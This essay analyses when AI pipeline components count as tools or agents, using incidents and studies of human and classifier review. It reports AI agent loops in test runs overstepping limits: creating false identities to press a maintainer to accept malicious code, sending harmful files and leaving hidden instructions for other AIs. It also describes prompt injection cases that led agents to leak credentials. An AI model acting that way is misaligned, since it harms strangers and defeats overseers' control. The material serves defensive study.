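GitLab recommends giving an agent more authority once it has shown that it is reliable and stays within its controls. In GitLab's example, a pilot tests whether an agent can diagnose failed pipelines and prepare fixes that developers accept, while cutting total effort by at least 25%. GitLab advises teams to set such criteria, and decide what happens if the agent meets them, before the pilot starts. This makes it harder to move the cut-off afterwards to suit the results, but the team still has to choose it.

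The team may need a lot of evidence. Suppose C proposes 200 releases in a week and reviewers find none of them harmful. At the 95% confidence level, the true rate of harmful proposals could still be as high as about 1.5%, which would mean three harmful releases a week if C became D. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 800, or about one a month, the team would need about 2,400 proposals without a harmful one. That would take twelve weeks, and the calculation assumes that reviewers catch every harmful proposal and that later changes resemble earlier ones.

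### Different cut-offs for different decisions

People who favour scales can accept that every permission needs a cut-off and still deny that the same cut-off should apply to every decision. A team has to decide how to test a component, what its credentials should allow and when a person should approve its actions. It can use the most relevant scale for each decision.

Testing should depend mainly on how much of the plan the model forms, so C and D need broader tests than B. Credentials should depend more on efficacy, so B and D need the tightest limits. GitLab's levels suit the decision about approval. A team can therefore give C demanding tests and few permissions, and give B simpler tests of its branches and strict limits on what it can release, without deciding which of the two is more autonomous.

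The same approach works within a component. GitLab has been developing a beta feature that lets a project's owners set each of an agent's tools to always allow, always ask or always deny. Previously, approving an agent for a project made all its tools available, including those that could delete things. With five tools there are 3^5, or 243, possible policies, compared with two if the only choice is whether to approve the agent. In D, the owners could allow log reading, require a person's approval for deployment, and deny edits to the release-freeze dates. GitLab (2026) recommends an organisation-wide policy for these choices, so that they don't depend on each team's habits.

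Credentials can be divided too. One key might allow the loop to restore the previous version of the shop, and another might allow it to release a new one. The team could let the loop use the first at any hour and require approval for the second. Each key is still either granted or withheld, but a mistake about one exposes less of the system.

Separate cut-offs can fail when permissions interact. For example, requiring approval for deployment achieves little if the shell tool can reach the production server without approval. The team has to consider what the permitted tools can do together, which a rating for each tool doesn't show.

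Some decisions also apply to the component as a whole. A company that keeps a register of its agents has to decide whether B belongs in it. It could avoid the word "agent" and register every component whose output can change production without approval. That rule would be easier to apply than a level number, but it is the same line as in the view about unreviewed effects, used for only one purpose.

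## Whether a fixed workflow is still a tool when its model's output triggers actions

Version B is the first case where the views differ, because its steps are fixed but its model's score can trigger a software release without review. Real incidents can help show whether the fixed steps or the missing review matters more. They range from a program with no model to agent loops with open internet access.

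### A trading program with no model

Knight Capital's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. On 1 August 2012, an accident with the router lost the firm over $460 million in about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces the accident to code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. New software reused a setting that had once switched the old code on. In the days before the launch, a technician copied the new software to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work.

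When orders with that setting arrived, seven servers processed them correctly and the eighth ran the old code. That code had once counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete. But in 2005 Knight had moved the counting function to another part of the program without retesting the old code, so the eighth server kept sending orders. The router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle charges over its safeguards, as the SEC (2013) announced.

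Before the market opened, the firm's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the old code, but staff didn't generally read messages of that type. Nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and nothing stopped the router automatically. While the orders were still going out, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code there too.

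According to the SEC, a retest in 2005 could have revealed the missing count, and a second check of the servers could have prevented the accident. Because the control flow was fixed, Knight could have foreseen the failure, but it didn't. The size of the loss then depended on the router's authority to trade and on how long it ran.

Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router. A component that adjusted to its own results might have stopped after a few seconds.

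### One model call and a fixed next step

The most direct test of version B would be a single model call whose output feeds a later step, but there is little evidence about real pipelines of this kind. The most relevant report is Rein Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, from Aikido Security, which sells tools for finding flaws in code. It describes GitHub and GitLab pipelines that put outsiders' text into prompts while giving the model access to powerful credentials. Underhill (2025) covered the findings on 4 December in *AI Agents Create Critical Supply Chain Risk in GitHub Actions*.

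Daelman says the pattern affected at least five Fortune 500 companies, although Aikido had confirmed a working attack in only some of the workflows. He demonstrates one case in detail, the issue-sorting step in Google's repository for Gemini CLI, its coding agent. The step ran an agent loop that could use four commands, one to print text and three to view, edit or comment on an issue. In a private copy of the repository with test credentials, Aikido opened an issue containing instructions, and the loop wrote the credentials into the text of that issue. Google fixed the problem within four days.

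All four commands were on a list that a developer had approved, but the harm came from the model output inserted into one of them.

Daelman's report shows that agent loops were vulnerable in practice, but it is less clear whether steps without one were affected. He lists GitHub's AI Inference among the products at risk, while noting that it isn't necessarily an agent like the others. But the danger he describes arises when a developer turns on an option that connects the model to GitHub's tools, and the step is then no longer a plain model call. He also warns about pipelines that insert a model's reply directly into a later command, though he doesn't demonstrate this in a pipeline without an agent.

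His warning still matters for classification because it separates two designs that look alike. In version B, the step after the model call compares a number with 3. Suppose another team asks a model for a one-line summary of each release and inserts the reply, unchecked, into a shell command that posts it to a website. This pipeline also makes one model call and always runs its steps in the same order. But a shell can treat parts of a text as commands, so a manipulated summary could make the job do things nobody planned, and the team couldn't test every possible reply.

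A fixed order of steps is therefore not enough to make a component a tool, even for people who classify by who chooses the next step. The code also has to limit what the model's output can trigger, for instance by accepting only a whole number from 1 to 10. B's worst outcome is then the release of a bad change. Without that limit, the worst outcome is whatever the job's credentials allow, much as in version D.

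People who classify by unreviewed effects would call both pipelines agents. They would still need the distinction to decide which one to fix first.

### Cline's issue sorter

Cline is an open-source coding assistant. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow to sort incoming issues. The workflow was fixed in outline. When anyone with a GitHub account opened an issue, it started an agent loop to analyse it. But the loop could also run shell commands, which is far more access than sorting issues requires. According to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Saoud Rizwan, 2026), the workflow's GitHub permissions let it read the code and change issues, but not change the code.

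The sorter had more authority than those permissions suggested. The security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan, *Clinejection*, 2026) found that it shared temporary storage with the workflow that published Cline's nightly test versions. Anyone who gained control of the sorter could tamper with files that the publishing workflow would later load, and so obtain its publishing credentials. Khan reported this on 1 January and tried several more times to reach the company. Cline acted only when he published his findings on 9 February, removing the sorter within 30 minutes.

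Cline also replaced its credentials, but it deleted the wrong one for npm, the service from which people install its command-line program, so the exposed credential still worked. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used it to publish an unauthorised version of the program, 2.3.0. Apart from the version number, the only change was an instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program that Cline's users hadn't asked for.

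The release was available for about eight hours. The security company StepSecurity detected it within 14 minutes, judging by the time in an article listed in the AI Incident Database. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) gives StepSecurity's count of roughly 4,000 downloads. The package normally has around 90,000 downloads a week, according to another article in the database, or about 4,300 in eight hours. So the unauthorised version seems to have spread at about the normal rate, as people and machines installed what looked like a routine update.

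Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the stored files around the start of February, but he says it is unclear whether that person got in through the issue sorter. He considers the sorter the most obvious route and presumes that the same person published the release. The incident is therefore better evidence of what Cline's design allowed than of what the intruder did.

People who draw the line by who chooses the next step and people who draw it by whether effects go unreviewed can both cite the Cline case as support. The first group can point out that sorting issues only requires choosing among a few labels. If Cline had used one model call to return a label and code to reject anything else, a malicious issue could at worst have got the wrong label. Cline instead used a loop that could run shell commands, so nobody could list in advance what an issue might make it do.

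The second group can point out that nobody checked the commands before they ran, and that the publishing workflow then loaded the stored files without checking them. The publishing workflow resembled Hardy's confused deputy, since it used its own credentials on material that somebody else could alter. This explains how a problem in a minor workflow could reach users, which the sorter's control flow alone doesn't.

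Changing either feature would probably have broken the chain, so the incident can't show which view is right. It does show how a team could misapply the view about unreviewed effects. A team that checked only the sorter's GitHub permissions would have concluded that it could affect only issues, and might have decided that review wasn't worth the trouble. To find the real effects, the team would have had to check everything the sorter shared with other workflows.

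A later review step could also fail. Cline told Khan that its production releases had required a maintainer's approval. But the credential for publishing nightly versions also worked for production versions, and anyone who held it could publish directly to npm without going through the approval workflow.

Classifying the sorter by its goals adds little here, because the outcome depended on what the loop could run, whether it was following its own task or an outsider's instructions.

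### When the check on who can start a loop fails

Cline had built its sorter with the Claude Code action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent on GitHub. By default, only people with permission to change a repository can start the action, but Cline had turned off this restriction so that the sorter would respond to everyone. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 1 June 2026) showed that the restriction could fail even when left on.

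The action checked whether the account that triggered it had permission to change the repository, but it let through every GitHub App, a kind of automated account that outsiders can create. In one of the action's two modes, an outsider could therefore start a loop that was meant to handle only trusted text. By default, the loop's credential allowed it to change the repository's code and workflow files. Anthropic's own repository for the action had a similar workflow, so an attacker could have altered the action and reached the projects that used it.

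RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January, and Anthropic fixed it on 16 January. Work on related problems continued until April. Anthropic rated the flaws 7.8 out of 10 for severity.

The faulty check was ordinary code with no model in it, and RyotaK found the mistake by reading the code. A team that relies on fixed code to keep untrusted input away from a loop needs that code to be correct. This check trusted a whole class of accounts because administrators usually install them.

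Microsoft (2026) describes a second flaw in the same product. The action ran shell commands in an isolated environment with the secrets removed, but ran its file-reading tool outside that environment. A manipulated loop could use the tool to read the key for Anthropic's service and potentially other credentials. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April, Anthropic fixed it on 5 May, and Microsoft published the details on 5 June. A read-only tool can therefore increase a loop's authority if it can read a key.

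Microsoft says that when such boundaries fail, a workflow is "no longer just automation" and becomes an AI agent inside the repository. Taken literally, this would make the classification depend on whether an attack succeeds, so a component could go from tool to agent without anyone changing it. If the test is who chooses the next step, the component was already an agent before the attack. Microsoft's remark is more useful as advice about which parts of a workflow a team has to defend.

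Microsoft also describes a bot whose loop could search and read files but only propose changes to them. In a copy of a large documentation project, someone opened an issue that looked like a feature request, and the bot responded with a proposal containing hidden malicious code. Microsoft believes the person was using the copy to test which instructions worked. The code would have reached the site's readers only if a maintainer or an automatic merging step had accepted the proposal. This setup is close to version C, and adding automatic merging would bring it close to version D without any change to the bot.

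### Loops that nobody wrote

Separately written workflows can also form a loop when the output of one triggers another. Suppose version B's team adds a repair workflow that starts when the shop's error rate rises. It sends the error messages to a model and submits the model's correction as a change. The submission starts version B, which scores the change and may release it. A release affects the error rate, which may start the repair workflow again.

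Each workflow has fixed steps and makes one model call. Together, the workflows change the program, observe the result and change it again, with no person involved. They do roughly what version D's loop does, although no developer wrote a loop.

Someone who classifies each workflow separately could miss this. B's code hasn't changed, and it can still only release a submitted change or wait for a person. But people used to write those changes, and now a model can write them too, so "release" can mean a much wider range of things. Someone who classifies together everything that runs between one human check and the next, as people who look for goals have reason to do, would notice the problem.

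By default, most events that a GitHub workflow causes with its own token do not start a new run, which breaks many of these chains. GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* lists the exceptions. An explicit request to start a workflow always works. Opening or updating a pull request (a proposed change) creates a run, but it waits until someone with permission to change the repository approves it. So if the repair workflow submits its correction as a pull request, by default a person must approve the next workflow before it runs.

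A developer can remove that person without changing any of the steps by giving the repair workflow a developer's personal token or an app's token instead of its own. The next workflow then starts automatically. GitHub illustrates the difference with two nearly identical workflows that add a label to each new issue. Only the one with a personal token starts the workflows that respond to new labels. Someone reviewing the team's pipelines would have to check both what each job does and which token it uses.

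GitHub's default rule also applies only to events. It wouldn't have separated Cline's two workflows, because they shared stored files and the publishing workflow started on a schedule. RyotaK found another kind of connection in Anthropic's repositories, where one workflow could edit issues and a more powerful one could read them. The second workflow trusted any issue that a trusted person had opened, even if someone had later changed the text. Anthropic has since made the action ignore issues edited after the trigger.

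Accidental loops and attacks can have the same cause. Anthropic fixed the flaw involving automated accounts by requiring a human account to start the action. This check keeps out the outsider's app, and according to a comment in the code, it is meant to prevent "bot-triggered loops."

### Loops with open internet access

Agent loops with a hard task, many steps and few restrictions are at the opposite extreme from Knight's router. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave such loops a cyber security challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, about 8%, the loops took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet.

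In the most serious case, a loop tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created false identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Other actions included sending harmful files to real people and leaving hidden instructions for other AI systems. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs.

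AISI chose permissive conditions to measure what the models could do. It gave the loops open internet access and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It didn't specifically tell them to avoid social engineering or stay off the rest of the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task appear to have no solution within its intended scope. The loops used the connection AISI had deliberately given them and didn't break out of their isolated machines, as Scientific American also reported.

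No developer had listed these actions. AISI had allowed internet access so that the loops could download software for the task, but the same permission also let them open accounts, write to strangers and submit code. This supports the argument that nobody can examine an open-ended loop's possible actions in advance. A team may learn very little about what will happen from a general description such as "internet access", even an accurate one.

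The runs also offer some support for the view that pursuing a goal is what separates an agent from a tool. AISI explains the behaviour mainly as persistence, since the loops kept trying new routes to a solution, and it suspects that nearly impossible tasks encourage more extreme attempts. But similar behaviour occurred in some runs where the loop had the information it needed to solve the task as intended, so obstacles don't fully explain it. AISI also can't tell when the models' outputs reflected an understanding that the targets were real.

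The 8% rate isn't an estimate for version D, which has a narrower task and whose team might allow no internet access. AISI says that the tested configurations aren't commercially available and that it has no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. The runs also weren't independent, because one loop left public messages, accounts and files on GitHub that later runs found and used. This connected runs that AISI had started separately, much as shared storage connected Cline's workflows.

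### The cases compared

The table includes version B for comparison, although none of these incidents involved a pipeline with its exact design.

| Case | Control flow | Authority | Untrusted input | Review before effects | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Fixed, no model | Send orders to exchanges | None involved | None | Poor; over $460 million lost |
| Version B | Fixed, one model call | Release the submitted change | Text of the change | None at scores of 3 or below | Partial; the team can restore the old version, but not undo every effect |
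| Google's issue sorter, 2025 (private test) | Agent loop in a fixed workflow | Edit issues, with credentials in reach | Text of the issue | None | Partial; a team can replace leaked credentials |
| Cline's issue sorter, 2025–26 | Agent loop in a fixed workflow | Run shell commands, with an indirect route to publishing | Issues from any GitHub user | None | Partial; Cline replaced the release, but users had to remove OpenClaw |
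| Claude Code action, 2026 (access flaw) | Agent loop in a fixed workflow | Change code and workflow files by default | Outsiders' text, because of a faulty check | Depends on the workflow | Poor if altered code had reached other projects |
| AISI's runs, 2026 | Open-ended agent loop | Open internet access | Web content, including material from earlier runs | None for most actions; a maintainer reviewed the submitted code | Partial; AISI and GitHub removed material, but messages had gone out |

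Knight's losses alone disprove the idea that fixed steps are enough to prevent serious damage. Google's sorter shows that a short list of approved commands may not be enough either, and Cline's sorter shows the same for limited permissions on one platform.

We can't tell from these cases how often any design fails. Only AISI's has a known number of runs, and those runs influenced each other. Nobody has counted the issue sorters that worked for months without trouble. Knight's loss was by far the largest, but that doesn't show that programs without models are more dangerous, because Knight's router could trade billions of dollars of shares and Cline's sorter couldn't.

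Differences in scrutiny also affect the comparison. Security researchers found most of the flaws, and they have reasons to examine popular agent products, such as bug bounties and publicity. If version B gave a harmful change a score of 2 and released it, the team would probably record an ordinary bad release and restore the old version, and outsiders might never hear about it. The lack of a well-documented incident with B's design is therefore weak evidence that the design is safe.

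No two of these cases differ in only one respect. Cline's sorter had a model, a loop, a shell and input from strangers, and Knight's router had none of these, so we can't tell from their outcomes how much the loop contributed. A team could measure this better by building the same issue sorter twice in an isolated copy of its repository, once as a model call that returns a label and once as an agent loop. It could then give both versions the same malicious issues, with the same credentials within reach, and count how often each did something other than sort.

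## Whether human approval makes a component a tool

Under the view about unreviewed effects, version C is a tool only if the approver really reviews its proposals. Version B would also become a tool if the team added an approval step and the approver really reviewed its proposals. Both classifications therefore depend partly on how often people reject the proposals they should reject, which researchers can measure.

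### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses two kinds of records. For Claude Code, the company has whole sessions and can see when users approve actions or interrupt. For its public API, through which other companies' software calls its models, it has a sample of 998,481 separate tool calls. Claude estimated how risky the action in each of these calls was and whether a person had any part in it.

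By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let everything run without approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn here lasts from when Claude Code starts working until it stops, so it can include many tool calls.)

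In the API sample, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, show some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks such as writing a compiler. Across all tasks, 73% of calls appear to have a person in the loop, and 0.8% (about 8,000 calls) appear irreversible.

Review may get weaker as people get used to the agent. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, calls per-action approval "a formality" and recommends building limits into the infrastructure instead. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust.

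Anthropic prefers a second reading, in which experienced users stop approving every action and instead monitor the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), its later analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, is consistent with this reading. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, and each prompt led to about ten actions. Someone who has chosen the plan might reasonably leave the individual commands to the agent and check the result.

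The figures are consistent with both readings. The rise in interruptions suggests that experienced users are still watching, but the most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing context or corrections (32%) and because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). A user who stops a run because it is slow may still fail to notice a harmful one. Interruptions may also have risen because experienced users take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

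The study also covers only one provider's models. Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the involvement figures as upper bounds. But the API data show each tool call in isolation, so a person may have reviewed the finished work without leaving a trace in the sample.

The monitoring reading also applies poorly to pipelines. The Claude Code figures come from interactive sessions, where a user has started the work and may be watching, but an event can start version D at three in the morning. The median Claude Code turn lasts only about 45 seconds, so even during the day, a person monitoring the run would have to notice a bad deployment almost immediately. Monitoring could replace approval in D only if somebody watched every run and the deployment waited long enough for that person to stop it.

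### What an approval rate can't show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Anthropic takes these rates as a sign that many people approve by reflex.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers approve requests without reading them, though they may well do so. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 of them are harmful. A perfect reviewer refuses those 10 and approves 99%, while a reviewer who reads nothing approves 100%. A third reviewer, who refuses 30 requests at random, has the lowest approval rate, 97%, but will probably miss all 10 harmful requests and is hardly better than the second. An approval rate mostly reflects how many requests deserved refusal, which nobody knows in ordinary use.

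Anthropic has a better argument in the same post. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so the same people are clearly able to say no. This is suggestive, but plans and permission prompts require different judgements. A user may reject a safe plan because they dislike it, but they seldom have a reason to dislike a request to run the tests.

Even an attentive reviewer may be unable to give a useful answer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions run automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports belong to both groups). One prompt asked for permission to run "python3 setup.py", a routine-looking command that runs whatever code the script contains, so the user couldn't have spotted the problem from the prompt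 alone.

### Tests with a known right answer

To find out whether reviewers are paying attention, someone has to give them requests they should refuse. The share they refuse is their catch rate.

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, recruited through a research vendor, to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked it. The blocking rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

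This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the 97%. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a mistake. Anthropic was also testing manual approval against a product feature it wanted to make the default. People looking after their own production server might do better, though they too would probably do worse as a session went on.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found more effective human review. In the experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another relied on a model's review, and a third set standing rules (allow, ask or never allow) for four kinds of action. The reported figures imply that people approving each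 action blocked roughly 60% of the overreach, compared with about 54% for the model and 40% for the standing rules.

The rules did badly mainly because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which sent most decisions back to them, and then approved many of the actions. A person approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that varied what the reviewer could see. In a hypothetical case, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A prompt injection leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the file was created.

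Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. The table gives the results for each of the four interfaces.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
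| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

People given more information approved fewer harmful requests, but they took about twice as long and refused slightly more legitimate ones. The study was exploratory, and the advantage of the organised version over the log is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 20 points better to 4 points worse. When the violation depended on several steps, people still approved 7 of 30 requests with each of the fuller interfaces.

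The catch rates in these experiments range from under 14% to about 76%, probably in part because harmful requests were more common in some experiments than in others. They made up half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment and more than a third in Yan's. Anthropic's testers saw only one, among dozens of routine prompts, while working on another task. If only 1% of a pipeline's releases are harmful, its reviewers' situation is much closer to that of Anthropic's testers. This explanation is a guess, because nobody ran all three designs on the same people.

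### More code, and less reading of it

Someone approving a permission prompt often has only a line or two to read, while a code reviewer has the whole change. Reviewers may still suffer from automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking it, though evidence about this in code review is thin. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. The model's comments redirected the developers' attention. They found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time.

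That matters for version C, though it differs slightly from accepting wrong advice. The loop's proposal comes with test results and a summary of past incidents, and the approver will probably look hardest at whatever the proposal mentions. If the loop never examined the payment code, the approver may not either.

Review volume is a better documented problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total volume grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as much to do.

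Over the study, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share that a person approved without comment stayed at around half. A silent approval is as ambiguous as a high approval rate, since the reviewer may have read everything and found nothing wrong. But the median reviewer kept writing about three commented reviews a month while silent approvals roughly doubled, which looks more like a lack of time than an improvement in the code.

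Yet the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise. The lost human review may have been catching few serious faults, or the automated reviewers may have caught them instead. The faults may also not have surfaced yet, or developers may have fixed them without undoing the earlier changes. He and colleagues take the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out slower damage. The study covered one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, where developers chose when to adopt them.

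Automated review may not relieve the pressure on people either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 randomly sampled developers and found no correlation between adopting AI review and having less difficulty keeping up.

### When a second model approves

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks actions. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no approval, but most riskier actions, such as shell commands, go to the classifier.

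The classifier receives the user's messages and the requested tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward allowing an action, and it removes the tools' results because they may contain injected instructions. In the first stage, the model returns a yes or no and errs on the side of blocking. If the answer is to block, a second stage reasons about the same material before deciding.

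The two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. They missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. With only about nine misses, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user said as permission. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, doesn't authorise overwriting the project's shared history.

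In the test with planted commands, auto mode blocked 89% of the 1,053 commands, far more than the testers did. The testers blocked only 6 of the 116 it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%. A tired human reviewer behind the classifier would have added almost nothing, partly because people also tended to miss the commands the classifier missed.

Two models can also share blind spots. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of a few short functions and asked models to review them. Claude found all five textbook bugs in every run. For bugs that required business knowledge missing from the code, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, and the range was the same across four review products using models from three families. The experiments were tiny, but they suggest that buying the reviewer from a different supplier isn't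 enough to make its mistakes independent.

Reviewing agents have done better at finding ordinary bugs in larger tests. Yang and colleagues tested agents on 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each with a bug that people later confirmed. The best agent listed the bug among its top five comments 71.9% of the time, up from a best of 47.7% five months earlier. Performance was as much as 25.5% lower on a large company's private code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project. Some agents also missed bugs because they trusted a misleading description or comment. Whoever wrote a change could fool version B in the same way.

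Suppose the team adds a classifier like this to version D, so that each deployment request waits for a check. Nobody reviews the classifier's answer before the harness acts on it, just as nobody reviews version B's low scores. If unreviewed effects make a system an agent, D and its classifier together are still an agent, although probably one that makes fewer harmful releases. If any check counted as approval, D would instead become a tool.

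A person's decision can still matter when it comes earlier. Under auto mode's default rules, the classifier should block production deployments, and the run ends if it blocks three actions in a row with no user present. D's team would therefore probably have to write an exception before D could deploy anything. By writing it, someone would approve deployments in advance without seeing any particular release. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

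### What it costs to review version B's releases

Suppose version B would deploy 140 of the team's 200 weekly changes without review, and 1% of those, or 1.4 a week, are harmful. The team decides to have a person approve all 140, which takes about 4.7 hours a week at two minutes each. The benefit depends almost entirely on the share of harmful changes the reviewer catches.

| Reviewer's catch rate | Harmful releases left per week | Review time per harmful change caught |
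|---|---|---|
| No review | 1.40 | – |
| 10% | 1.26 | 33 hours |
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's test | 1.21 | 25 hours |
| 50% | 0.70 | 6.7 hours |

B nominally has the same review gate in the last three rows, so it counts as a tool in each under the view about unreviewed effects. But at a 10% catch rate, about nine in ten harmful releases still reach users. Calling that pipeline "human-approved" is accurate but would mislead anyone who took it to mean that a person had prevented the harm.

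More code either weakens the gate or takes more of the reviewer's time. If the team's output grew 2.09 times, as it did per developer in the company that He and colleagues studied, B would have about 293 changes a week to deploy. Reviewing them at the same pace would take 9.8 hours. If the reviewer still had only 4.7 hours, each change would get about 57 seconds.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited and compares a guard that sends a person 5 actions a day to approve with one that sends 500. By the three-hundredth routine approval, the person is likely to approve without careful review, so the second guard can be less safe even though it asks about more actions. This suggests spending the 4.7 hours on fewer changes.

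For example, the team could review only the 40 changes that scored exactly 3, taking seven minutes on each. Suppose the extra time raises the catch rate to 80%. If those 40 include 80% of the harmful changes, the reviewer catches 64% of all harmful changes and 0.5 a week get through, which is better than catching half. If they include only half of the harmful changes, the reviewer catches 40% and 0.84 a week get through. Selective review therefore catches more only if the model's scores separate harmful changes from safe ones well, which the team can't assume.

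### What a review gate needs

For B, the reviewer first needs to see the change itself as well as the score. For C, the reviewer also needs to know what the loop read, which tests it ran and what it left out. Organising these facts around the likely consequence may help, but reviewers still need access to the underlying evidence, because a summary can omit the step that matters.

Reviewers also need enough time. If 140 changes are waiting and the reviewer has one free hour, each change gets about 26 seconds. The team then has to add reviewers, release fewer changes or decide openly which ones will go out without review.

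Competence is harder to check, and it may decline as people write and read less code themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a randomised study in which using AI while learning a new programming library impaired developers' understanding and their ability to read and debug code. The paper proposes that independent auditors pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI. If they can't, further development and any release that depends on the work would stop until they can. The proposal is for AI laboratories, but a smaller team could ask its approvers to explain a few of last month's releases.

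The reviewer must also be able to refuse a change in practice. At a company that measures engineers by merged pull requests, as in the study by He and colleagues, refusing a colleague's change makes that target harder to meet. A team can check whether reviewers have this power by looking at what happened after past refusals. If a manager usually overruled them, or the author resubmitted the same change to someone else, the approval step has little effect.

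Finally, the team needs to measure the catch rate. It can do this by planting changes with known faults and making sure that the release job discards them even if a reviewer approves them. It can't use real harmful changes, because it doesn't know about all the ones that reviewers missed. If reviewers catch 10 of 20 planted changes, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. If they catch 50 of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%.

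Planting all 20 harmful changes in one week would give reviewers about 15 times as many as usual, which would probably make them more alert. Planting two a week for ten weeks would be closer to normal. Reviewers who know about the test may also be more careful while it lasts. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more thoroughly. The extra care may end when the test does, which is a reason to keep planting harmful changes.

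The team should also count how many good changes the reviewers refuse, because a reviewer who refuses everything will catch every harmful change. It then has to decide what result is good enough. If it can tolerate one harmful release every two weeks, and B would otherwise make 1.4 a week, its reviewers need to catch at least 64%. Anthropic's testers would have fallen far short of that. The people given the most information in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues might have met it, though they had to refuse half of what they saw, rather than one change in a hundred.

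## Conditions that make the line hold in a working pipeline

Even reviewers with enough time and good information miss some harmful changes, so an approval step alone can't keep a component in the role of a tool. The rest of the pipeline has to limit the damage when the model is wrong, when an outsider has manipulated it, or when the reviewer approves without reading. If it does, calling the component a tool means that certain changes won't happen whatever the model returns, and other people can check whether that is true.

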